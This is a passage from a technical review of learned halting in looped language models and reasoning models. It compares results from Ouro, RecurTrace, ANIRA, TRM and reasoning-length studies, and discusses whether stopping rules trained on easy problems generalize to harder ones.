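A step that reduced the loss by 0.05 nats gives a continuation target of 0.90, and a step that did not reduce it gives 0.44, so the target hazard never exceeds 56%. A gate that matched its targets exactly would need three steps to reach a cumulative halting threshold of 90%, even on a token whose loss did not fall after step 1.

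The target also depends on the step just taken rather than the next one, which works if improvement is gradual. On a problem where the answer doesn't improve at all for several steps, the same target would teach the gate to stop before the improvement begins.

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the second stage raised accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 steps.

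### Running Ouro past four steps

Zhu and colleagues also ran Ouro for five to eight steps. They forced every token to take the same number of steps, so these results measure how well the block works, not the gate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The reasoning versions write out their working. OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition problems.

| Benchmark | Model | 2 steps | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
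|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.4B base | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| MMLU | 2.6B base | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.4B reasoning | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 2.6B reasoning | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.6B reasoning | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

On multiple-choice questions, the extra steps lowered scores by two or three points. On competition problems, the larger model lost about half its accuracy by step 8. One reason may be that a written solution contains many tokens, each computed at the unfamiliar depth, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller reasoning model lost much less.

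Accuracy peaks at three to five steps on both MMLU and the competition problems. If harder questions needed more steps and the block could use them, the peak should come later on the competition problems, so a better gate with a higher cap would probably not have helped much.

Zhu and colleagues describe the models as trained with at most four steps, but the first 3 trillion of the 7.7 trillion training tokens used eight. They switched to four because training had become unstable. The block therefore had some early training on steps 5 to 8, but none during the last 4.7 trillion tokens.

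Running a looped model for more steps than it was trained with doesn't always make it worse. *UpLoop* (2026) converts an ordinary language model into a looped one. A version trained with three steps raised its average score from 58.07 to 58.55 when it ran for four, close to the 58.70 of a version trained with four. This small gain from one extra step is only weak evidence about longer runs.

### How many steps tokens really take

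*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, by researchers at Apple, compares two losses for training looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a cap of eight steps. The mixture loss blends a token's states from all eight steps, weighted by their stopping probabilities, and scores only the prediction from the blend, much as ACT does. The per-step loss scores the prediction at every step separately, as PonderNet does.

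The researchers then counted how many steps tokens actually ran, both on average and in batches of 32, where the server has to wait for the slowest token. They also measured the released Ouro model.

| Model | Cap | Stopping threshold | Average predicted by the halting unit | Average run | Run by a group of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370M, mixture loss | 8 | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| 370M, per-step loss, strong prior | 8 | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
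| Ouro 2.6B | 4 | 50% | 3.41 | 3.55 | 3.96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 4 | 90% | 3.41 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With the mixture loss, more than 10% of the probability usually remained on step 8, so with a 90% threshold most tokens ran all eight steps. A lower threshold shortened the runs but made predictions much worse, because training had never scored the state of a single step. Even after all eight steps, reading only the last state instead of the blend made predictions worse by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, compared with a difference of only 0.24 between the smallest and largest models.

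The per-step loss removed this drawback but didn't shorten the runs by itself. With $\beta = 0.01$, tokens still ran for more than six steps under a threshold of just 5%, probably again because the weighting made training improve mainly the late steps that the halting unit already favored. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 made the early steps usable, and tokens then stopped after about three steps with little loss of quality.

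For harder inputs, it matters more which tokens get the extra steps. The researchers sorted tokens into five equal groups by how badly the model predicted them after all eight steps. These are the results for the 370M model with the per-step loss and the strong prior:

| Group of tokens | Average steps run | Loss reduction from step 1 to step 8, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 2.06 | 0.01 |
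| Second | 2.69 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 3.06 | 0.28 |
| Fourth | 3.11 | 0.20 |
| Hardest fifth | 3.21 | 0.09 |

The hardest tokens got the most steps, but extra steps helped most on tokens of medium difficulty. A token can be hard to predict because predicting it takes more computation, or because nothing in the text determines it, as with the name of a new character in a story. The halting unit seems to respond to both kinds of difficulty, although extra steps can help only with the first.

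Ouro's gate did better at this. At a threshold of 5%, when the gate gave a token more than one step, the last one reduced the loss by more than 1.1 nats on average, and the next would have reduced it by less than 0.05. About 12% of tokens ran to the cap of four steps, and the fourth still reduced their loss by an average of 1.14 nats. These tokens are the most likely to benefit from a fifth step, but the forced runs of Zhu and colleagues don't show whether they would, because those runs gave every token the extra steps and averaged the results.

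At higher thresholds the gate tends to stop late. Olszowiec and colleagues, whose results Pagadala summarizes, found that in most of the eight looped models they tested, the large majority of tokens reached their final prediction at step 1, while Ouro's gate fired several steps after the prediction had settled. Ouro's released code doesn't save the remaining steps anyway. It runs all four and then chooses which one to read out. (Simple rules based on confidence or convergence often choose about as well as the gate.)

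### A minimum of two steps

*RecurTrace* (September 2026) adds a loop to pretrained Qwen3 models by repeating three of their middle layers, and keeps the Qwen3 weights frozen throughout. The researchers first trained small added modules that carry information between steps, running the loop for one to eight steps. They then froze these modules and trained a halting unit, which processes the question once and sets the number of steps the model uses for every token of its answer. The unit's training label was "continue" if any later step, up to step 16, would reduce the loss on the answer by more than 0.01 nats.

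Without a minimum number of steps, this unit mostly stopped at step 1. The researchers therefore required at least two steps, a number they chose using held-out questions. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,400 questions from MathQA, a set of math word problems.

| Stopping rule | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 step | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Always 2 steps | 2.00 | 54.7% |
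| Always 8 steps | 8.00 | 53.6% |
| Always 16 steps | 16.00 | 47.5% |
| ACT or PonderNet training | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| ACT or PonderNet training, at least 2 steps | 2.00 | 54.7% |
| *RecurTrace*, at least 2 steps | 2.04 | 56.9% |

The ACT and PonderNet units always stopped as early as the rules allowed, at every penalty strength the researchers tried. Few questions benefited from more steps, so the penalty outweighed the gain. The researchers point out that a frozen network makes early stopping more likely, because training the halting unit can't change the block to make later steps useful.

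*RecurTrace*'s own halting unit stopped at the minimum number of steps on 97.3% of questions. It ran longer on only about 65 questions, and the answer changed from wrong to right on 56 of them and from right to wrong on 3. A minimum therefore prevents collapse to step 1 but doesn't make the unit use many steps. The cap was 16 steps, but no question ran past step 8, the deepest step in training. The training data also included MathQA questions, so the experiment doesn't test halting on problems harder than those in training.

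The unit also became less reliable at later steps. At step 1, it ranked a question that would benefit from continuing above one that wouldn't 76% of the time. By step 8 this had fallen to 64%, compared with 50% for chance. On a problem that needed many steps, the unit would have to choose to continue many times, with decreasing reliability.

Stopping at the best step for every question, chosen with knowledge of the answer, would have raised accuracy only to 61.0%. The model answered the other 39% of questions incorrectly at every step up to 16, so most of the errors come from limits on what it can compute rather than when it stops.

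### Word problems with added clauses

ANIRA's step counts rose with problem size on algorithmic tasks. Moosa and colleagues also added its two halting designs to a looped version of the language model Llama, capped at eight steps. They trained the model further on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text and tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems generated from templates. One harder version of the set adds one clause to each question, and another adds two.

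| Questions | Always 8 steps: accuracy | ANIRA-E: accuracy | ANIRA-E: steps | ANIRA-O: accuracy | ANIRA-O: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One added clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two added clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

Accuracy fell from about 45% to 5%, but neither design took more steps. Early stopping probably didn't cause the fall, since the model that always ran eight steps did no better on the longest questions. ANIRA-O reached nearly the same accuracy as that model with half as many steps.

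The number of added clauses is only a rough measure of difficulty, because one clause may add a simple subtraction while another changes how the whole problem has to be set up. The step counts are also averages per answer token, so they may not rise if a longer problem requires more written working but each token remains about as easy to compute. Moosa and colleagues caution that step counts on natural language are hard to interpret.

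### Ending written reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. It ends the working by producing a special marker. Before every token, the model assigns this marker a probability, which is a hazard in PonderNet's sense:

$$\lambda_n = P(\text{end marker at position } n \mid \text{question and reasoning so far}).$$

Training shapes this probability along with all the others, so the model also learns when to stop reasoning. The limit on output tokens acts as the step cap.

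Small chances of stopping could add up here too. If the marker had a constant probability of 0.01% at each token, half of all runs would end within about 7,000 tokens. But many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Zhu and colleagues, for example, sampled Ouro's reasoning only from the most probable tokens that together held 70% of the probability. A marker at 0.01% would almost never be among them, so the reasoning can continue until the marker becomes fairly likely.

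A version of the forced exit is also possible with written reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the length of the shortest initial part of its reasoning from which the model can answer correctly. It treats anything after that point as unnecessary or harmful. The same problem can therefore be easy for one model and hard for another, even if both write equally long solutions.

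### Reasoning length on harder problems

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) reported that reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy fell to almost zero. The puzzles included Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be together. The decline in length was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

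Critics raised two objections to interpreting this as premature halting. One was that the full answer to a large puzzle can be too long to write. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the shortest solution for $N$ disks as $2^N-1$ moves, which is 32,767 moves for 15 disks. At five tokens per move, the list would take more than 160,000 tokens. A model may describe the method and stop because the list is too long, and a scorer who expects every move will mark the answer wrong.

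The other objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people, so longer reasoning could not have produced a valid list of moves.

The second objection affects only one type of puzzle. The first explains low scores on long lists better than it explains short reasoning, since a length limit alone would cut off long runs rather than make the models stop well before reaching it. Still, a model might stop early on a list it can't finish. The decline in reasoning length would count as premature halting only if the same models would have found the right answers by reasoning for longer, and the decline alone can't show that.

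Measurements from 2026 mostly show the opposite pattern, with models writing more on problems they fail to solve. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four 2025 models (GPT-5, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2) on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Their average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest level to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, and the other three scored below 1% on the hardest level.

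Newer models show the same tendency when they work with tools. *AutoformBench* (November 2026) has models translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that a computer can check. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, successful runs ended early, while failed runs often continued until the budget ran out. Deciding when to stop is easier in this task than in most written reasoning, which has no equivalent to running Lean to see whether the work passes.

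Long runs can also force experimenters to limit a model's reasoning effort. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which tests models on very hard questions, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro below their maximum effort because they otherwise timed out too often. It counted a question as wrong after three failed attempts to get an answer, so some of the recorded errors may be runs that had not finished.

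Many current models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort, which moves the stopping point much as a threshold does in a looped network. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at several effort levels on chains of statements about who stands in front of or behind whom. Low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points over no reasoning. The model was nearly perfect up to length 1,024 at medium and high effort, but at low effort its consistency between two equivalent versions of the same question fell to 78.0% at that length.

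These low-effort failures are the recent results closest to premature halting, since the same model succeeded when set to reason more. They aren't a strict test, because changing the effort level can change how the model reasons as well as how long. Failures remained in a separate test at length 2,048.

More reasoning doesn't help equally on all problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared shorter and longer solutions that a model wrote for the same question. On easy questions, length made little difference. On questions the model could sometimes solve, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct solutions. On the hardest questions, accuracy stayed low at every length. The researchers did not set these lengths, so a long solution may be a sign that the model was already making mistakes rather than the reason it failed.

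Output length may also reflect the size of a problem more than its difficulty. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) measured the difficulty of logic puzzles by how much work a conventional solving program needed. In one group of puzzles, the correlation between this difficulty and a model's token count was 0.33, but fell to −0.01 once the researchers accounted for the length of the formula. No consistent relationship appeared across the models and budgets. In one set, 26% of runs ended at or near the token limit, so their lengths are only lower bounds.

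### When the training data are not public

All these results compare easier problems with harder ones. To tell whether a problem is harder than the training data, researchers also need to know the hardest comparable problem in that data. Banino and colleagues knew this for parity because they chose the number of nonzero elements themselves. The developers of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash have not published their training data, so outsiders can't determine how hard the hardest training problems were.

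It can be hard to tell whether a problem is harder than the ones a language model trained on. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 12 disks might be much harder, but its solution might also appear on a web page, or the developer might have trained the model on automatically generated puzzles of that size. Low accuracy doesn't settle the question, since models also fail on kinds of problems they have trained on. New puzzles with new names rule out memorized answers, but they may be no harder than the training puzzles.

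The same uncertainty affects the number of steps. If a model writes 60,000 tokens on a hard puzzle, this is step-count extrapolation only if its training solutions were shorter. Unless the company publishes the lengths of those solutions, nobody outside it can tell whether the model has gone beyond the range it was trained on.

Publishing the training data only partly helps establish whether a test input is harder than that data. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro entirely on open datasets and report the number of steps at every stage, so its depth limits are known. Finding the hardest algebra problem among its 7.7 trillion training tokens would still require a way to measure difficulty across all of them. *RecurTrace* uses synthetic tasks that need more reasoning steps than its own training examples, but it starts from Qwen3 models, whose original training data are not public. The tasks are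 harder than what the added loop trained on, but may not be harder than what the original model had already learned.

*Thinking Past the Answer* defines the amount of reasoning a model needs on a problem using only the model and the right answer, so this amount could serve as a measure of difficulty when no other is available. Researchers could rank new problems by it and check whether the model stops before or after reaching it. This would show how the model's stopping decisions change as problems get harder for it, but researchers would still need the training problems to determine where its training range ends.

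## What this means for training on easy problems

People often can't label the hardest problems reliably. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites physics questions that PhD holders and doctoral students get wrong up to 40% of the time. In easy-to-hard supervision, developers instead train a model on problems that people can label and hope that it will also solve harder ones. If the model also learns when to stop, they are hoping both that its computation still works on harder problems and that its stopping rule gives the computation time to finish.

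### How far easy labels carry over

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data:

$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 58% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, then easy training has recovered 80% of the benefit of hard training. On four sets of questions, language models usually recovered between 70% and 100% of that benefit. The share fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

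Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. That explanation can't apply to a small network that learns addition from scratch.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They trained evaluators, models that score solutions, on competition problems of levels 1 to 3, then used them on levels 4 and 5, where they had only the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the evaluator's scores as a reward reached 34.0% on a test covering all five levels. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% by writing 1,024 solutions to each problem and using the scores to choose an answer.

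This is mildly encouraging for learned halting, because a halting unit that predicts whether the current answer is right is a kind of evaluator. But Sun and colleagues' evaluators were full language models that read a whole written solution, whereas a halting unit is usually a tiny layer that reads one state.

Early results were mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that chess models trained only on easy puzzles did worse on hard puzzles than models trained on hard puzzles or on the full range of difficulty.

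Later work has found narrower limits. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels, according to how thousands of language models had done on them. They then trained models on one level at a time. The gains were largest at neighboring levels and shrank with distance, and some models ended up worse on distant levels than they had been without training. Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies were too optimistic because they mostly relied on human ratings of difficulty, which say little about what models find hard. (Their hardest level may also contain more questions with faulty answer keys, which no training could help with.)

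How well training on easy problems carries over to hard ones also depends on the training method. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes using only easy ones. Its precision was 40.1% on easy mazes and 6.0% on hard ones after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 97.0% and 57.2% after reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems improved results on hard ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning did best, although accuracy still fell as the problems got more complex.

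We can learn little about stopping from these experiments, because a model that picks one of four options in a single pass doesn't decide when to stop. Hase and colleagues did include school math problems on which the model had to write out its reasoning and end it. The easy problems took 2 or 3 steps of reasoning and the hard ones 6 to 11, and fine-tuning on the easy problems seemed to carry over to the hard ones less well than it did on the other datasets.

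### Why the stopping rule has to generalize too

The concern about learned halting follows from three assumptions:

1. People can label only the easy problems.
2. The hard problems take more steps, each of which depends on the one before.
3. Training has shaped the stopping rule only on problems that a few steps can solve.

If all three hold, both the halting rule and the computation it controls have to work on problems harder than any they were trained on. Their success rates multiply. If the computation reaches a right answer at some step on 80% of the hard problems (the oracle accuracy), and the rule stops at a right step on 70% of those, the model gets 56% of the hard problems right.

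Each of these assumptions sometimes fails. If people can easily check an answer, they don't need a label, and developers can train both the block and the halting unit on hard problems. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check even if the puzzle is very hard to solve. An evaluator like Sun and colleagues' could also supply a training signal on hard problems, as long as its scores stay accurate on them.

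Hard problems don't always need more steps. A question may be hard because the model lacks a fact that more computation won't supply. Kordi and colleagues measured the correlation between the number of reasoning steps in a math problem and its difficulty for language models. It was 0.49 on school word problems but −0.08 on competition problems.

Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, name the case where the second assumption does hold. They call a test problem "complexity out-of-distribution" if even its simplest solution is more complex than that of any training problem, for instance because it takes more steps. They argue that more training data can't solve this, because someone can always pose a problem with a longer solution, so a model must be able to extend its computation as it runs.

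### Testing the rule and the computation together

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, came close to testing the whole argument. They adapted the smaller Ouro model, whose exit gate learned to stop during its original training, to choose among listed answers. They trained it with eight steps on two artificial tasks. In a liar chain, each person says that another lies or tells the truth, and the model must work out whether the last person is truthful. In the other, people swap objects in pairs, and the model must say who ends up with a particular object. Training covered chains of up to 8 statements and objects that changed hands up to 8 times, while the test went up to 16.

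| Task | Average halt step at length 1 | At length 8 | At length 16 | Accuracy on lengths 9 to 16 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar chains | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 72.6% | 50% |
| Object swaps | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 63.7% | 20% |

The gate kept stopping later as lengths went beyond the training range, even though Gan and colleagues had frozen it and never trained it on either task. On liar chains, its average stopping point was so close to the cap of eight that it might have stopped later with a higher cap.

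The accuracy figures come from running all eight steps on every problem, so stopping early can't explain the errors. Running more than eight steps didn't help. On these tasks, the stopping rule seems to have generalized better than the computation.

The results also support the assumption that some problems need serial steps. A model with three times as many parameters that reads the question in a single pass scored 50.0% on the longer liar chains. Four times as much training raised this only to 51.5%.

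### Setting a large budget

We could avoid relying on the stopping rule by giving every problem far more steps than it is likely to need. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that this works on Sudoku. TRM, the small recursive network, normally runs for at most 16 steps. They ran two trained versions of it for 512 steps on 1,000 very hard puzzles. The version with attention solved 87.5% of them, up from 59.2%, and the version without it solved 91.9%, up from 74.4%.

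A person still has to choose the step budget. In the version with attention, half of the late solutions came after step 62, so a budget of 60 steps would have seemed generous but missed at least half of them. Krishna and colleagues could tell that 512 steps helped because they had the correct answers to check against.

A large step budget can also lower accuracy. On a mixed set of about 10,000 questions, Gan and colleagues' model scored 72.0% at step 8 and 70.1% at step 16.

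Before relying on a large budget for hard problems, developers would need to check that the block still works at that depth. They can do part of this without labels by doubling the budget and counting how many answers change. If a problem has only one right answer and the model's answer changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong. So if a share $c$ of the answers change, the average accuracy at the two depths can be at most

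$$1 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

If 60% of the answers change between steps 100 and 200, average accuracy is at most 70%. If none change, average accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Relying on a stable state

The exact halt step matters less if the network keeps the solution once it has found it. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, the version with attention solved 875 puzzles at some point in the 512 steps. It never lost the solution on 859 of them, and on the other 16 it lost the solution but later recovered it.

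The network's state also settled after it solved a puzzle. At step 16, one part of the state was changing by about 2.5% per step on puzzles the network had already solved, and by 76% on those it would solve later. A settled state was therefore a good sign that these networks had finished. It was much less useful for predicting which unsolved puzzles they would eventually solve, because at step 16 the state was changing about as much on puzzles they would solve later as on puzzles they never solved.

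Settling doesn't guarantee a right answer, since the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can settle on wrong ones. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) suggest a stricter test: whether a network reaches the same final state from different starting states. They studied networks designed to run until their state settles, and found that those that reached the same final state more consistently were more accurate on harder problems. Encouraging this property during training improved accuracy on those problems, and discouraging it reduced accuracy.

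A developer can also apply the test to a single problem, without knowing the answer, by running the network on it from several random starting states and comparing the results. Among networks that did well on familiar problems, agreement was strongly correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar ones. But a network that has learned a slightly wrong procedure could reach the same wrong answer from every start. The developer still has to check how often the agreed answers are right on a new kind of hard problem to know how far to trust agreement there.

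### Relying on confidence

Confidence signals need no labels when the model is running, but developers need labels to find out how often answers at a given confidence level are correct. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested two common signals on the written reasoning of five language models. One ends the reasoning once the model is more than 95% confident in a trial answer, and the other once the model has given the same trial answer three times in a row. Across five benchmarks, the answer was wrong 44% of the time when the confidence signal first triggered and 64% of the time when the repetition signal did. On the hardest benchmarks, two sets of competition problems, these error rates reached 69% and 83%.

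Not all of these errors need be premature halts, but a threshold of 95% clearly didn't mean a 95% chance of being right.

Extra steps can also raise confidence without improving the answer. In Gan and colleagues' model, average confidence rose from 77% at step 1 to 87% at step 8 on right answers, and from 57% to 66% on wrong ones. With enough steps, a rule that stops at a set confidence level may stop on a wrong answer simply because confidence has drifted upward.

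In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting a language model to judge whether statements are true without labels for the task itself. One was to train a small classifier on very easy statements, which compare two numbers, and then apply it to harder material. On a mix of math solutions and political opinions with no right answer, a good method should be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions. Every method they tested was about equally confident about both. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed when nobody has labels for the real task.

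(Easy labels did help in one of their tests. With the larger of two language models, the classifier trained on number comparisons was better at detecting malicious computer commands than methods trained on unlabeled commands that were almost all harmless.)

Learning the exit rule from data doesn't remove the problem. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a rule to end written reasoning once the answer has appeared, and the rule best balances accuracy with shorter reasoning when the test questions resemble its training data.

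### An example with 1,000 labeled problems

Suppose a team has 1,000 labeled problems, 100 for each length from 1 to 10 operations. It wants to solve 500 unlabeled problems that take 20 operations.

If the team trains on all 1,000 problems, it can't test how the network does on longer ones. It could instead train on the 700 with up to 7 operations and hold back the 300 with 8 to 10. Suppose the network then gets 94% of the held-back problems right, and halts on average at step 9 for problems with 7 operations and at step 12 for those with 10. At that rate of one extra step per operation, it should halt at about step 22 on the hard problems.

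The team then runs the 500 hard problems with a cap of 60 steps. The average halt step is 21, as the team hoped, but it could be the same even if every answer were wrong.

| | Answers right | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps rise | The rule and the computation both carried over | The computation failed, or the steps didn't rise enough |
| Steps stay flat | The problems needed no more steps, or had a shortcut | The run stopped too soon, or more steps wouldn't have helped |

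The team can find its row from the step counts, but it needs labels, or some other way to check the answers, to find its column. Both columns occur in practice. The 34-digit adder took more steps and was right, while ANIRA took more steps on textbook problems of unfamiliar sizes and was mostly wrong.

If the average halt step had stayed at 12, the team could have forced the network to continue to step 22. If many answers changed, the halt step would matter, though the team couldn't tell whether the later answers were better or worse. If hardly any changed, premature halting would be an unlikely explanation, unless the network needed more than 22 steps.

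Labeling a few hard problems would help a great deal. The team might pay experts to solve 30 of the 500 problems, chosen at random. If the network's error rate were 10%, it would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. A perfect score would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 10%. The team could also use these 30 problems to compare several stopping rules, but it would then need newly labeled problems to test the best one.

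### Is a late halt a warning?

If runs that go wrong tend to be long, developers could use the halt step to decide which answers to check. Dillon's *Speed is Confidence* (January 2026) found this pattern on Sudoku. Dillon ran 12 copies of each puzzle, using differently trained TRM networks and rotated versions of the grid, with a cap of 16 steps, and took the answer from whichever copy halted first. TRM's halting unit learns to predict whether the current answer is right, so an early halt means that it soon predicted a correct answer.

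At least one copy halted at the first step on 86.3% of the puzzles, and 99.2% of those answers were right. When the first halt came after eight or more steps, 78% of the answers were right, so the error rate was more than 25 times as high as for first-step halts.

A late halt is a reason to check an answer but not to discard it, since most answers from the long runs were still right. An early halt doesn't rule out an error. The method got 97.2% of the puzzles right overall, and about a quarter of its mistakes (0.7 of 2.8 percentage points) came from runs that halted at the first step.

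Dillon's training and test puzzles came from the same collection and all had 17 digits filled in, so the test set was not designed to be harder. The results show that the halt step predicts errors on familiar kinds of puzzles, but leave open whether it does so on harder ones. Dillon also measured how much work a conventional solver needed for each puzzle, which correlated strongly with the halt step (0.73). Researchers could use this measure to build a harder test by training only on puzzles that the solver finishes quickly and testing on those that take it longest.

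Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions from two language models on four benchmarks. The correct solutions were consistently shorter, and some of the incorrect ones were very long.

In Gan and colleagues' model, the step at which the answer last changed also helped predict whether it was right. Answers that never changed after step 1 were right 82.2% of the time, compared with 35.6% of those that last changed at step 8. Developers can record this step without labels, but only by running every step. The exit gate was a weaker guide to difficulty. It stopped the model after an average of 4.2 steps on questions that three other models all answered correctly, and after 4.8 on questions that none of them did.

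A run that reaches its cap is harder to interpret. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, the version of TRM with attention had 408 puzzles still unsolved at step 16, but it solved 283 of them by step 512. Reaching the cap can therefore mean the network needs more time, so it is sensible to let such a run continue before giving up.

Reaching the cap at least makes the problem visible. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* separates its failures into timeouts, where the network never finds a complete solution, and wrong answers. A developer can count timeouts on unlabeled problems, but can't tell wrong answers from successes without checking them.

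A late halt also becomes ambiguous on problems harder than the training data. If the stopping rule works, every hard problem should run longer than the easy ones did, so a warning set at step 8 on easy problems might flag all of them. It makes more sense to compare each run with the number of steps expected for a problem of its size. In the example with 20 operations, a halt near step 22 would be normal. The team should look more closely at runs that reach the cap of 60 and at runs that stop at step 9, since a warning for late halts will never catch a network that stops too early.
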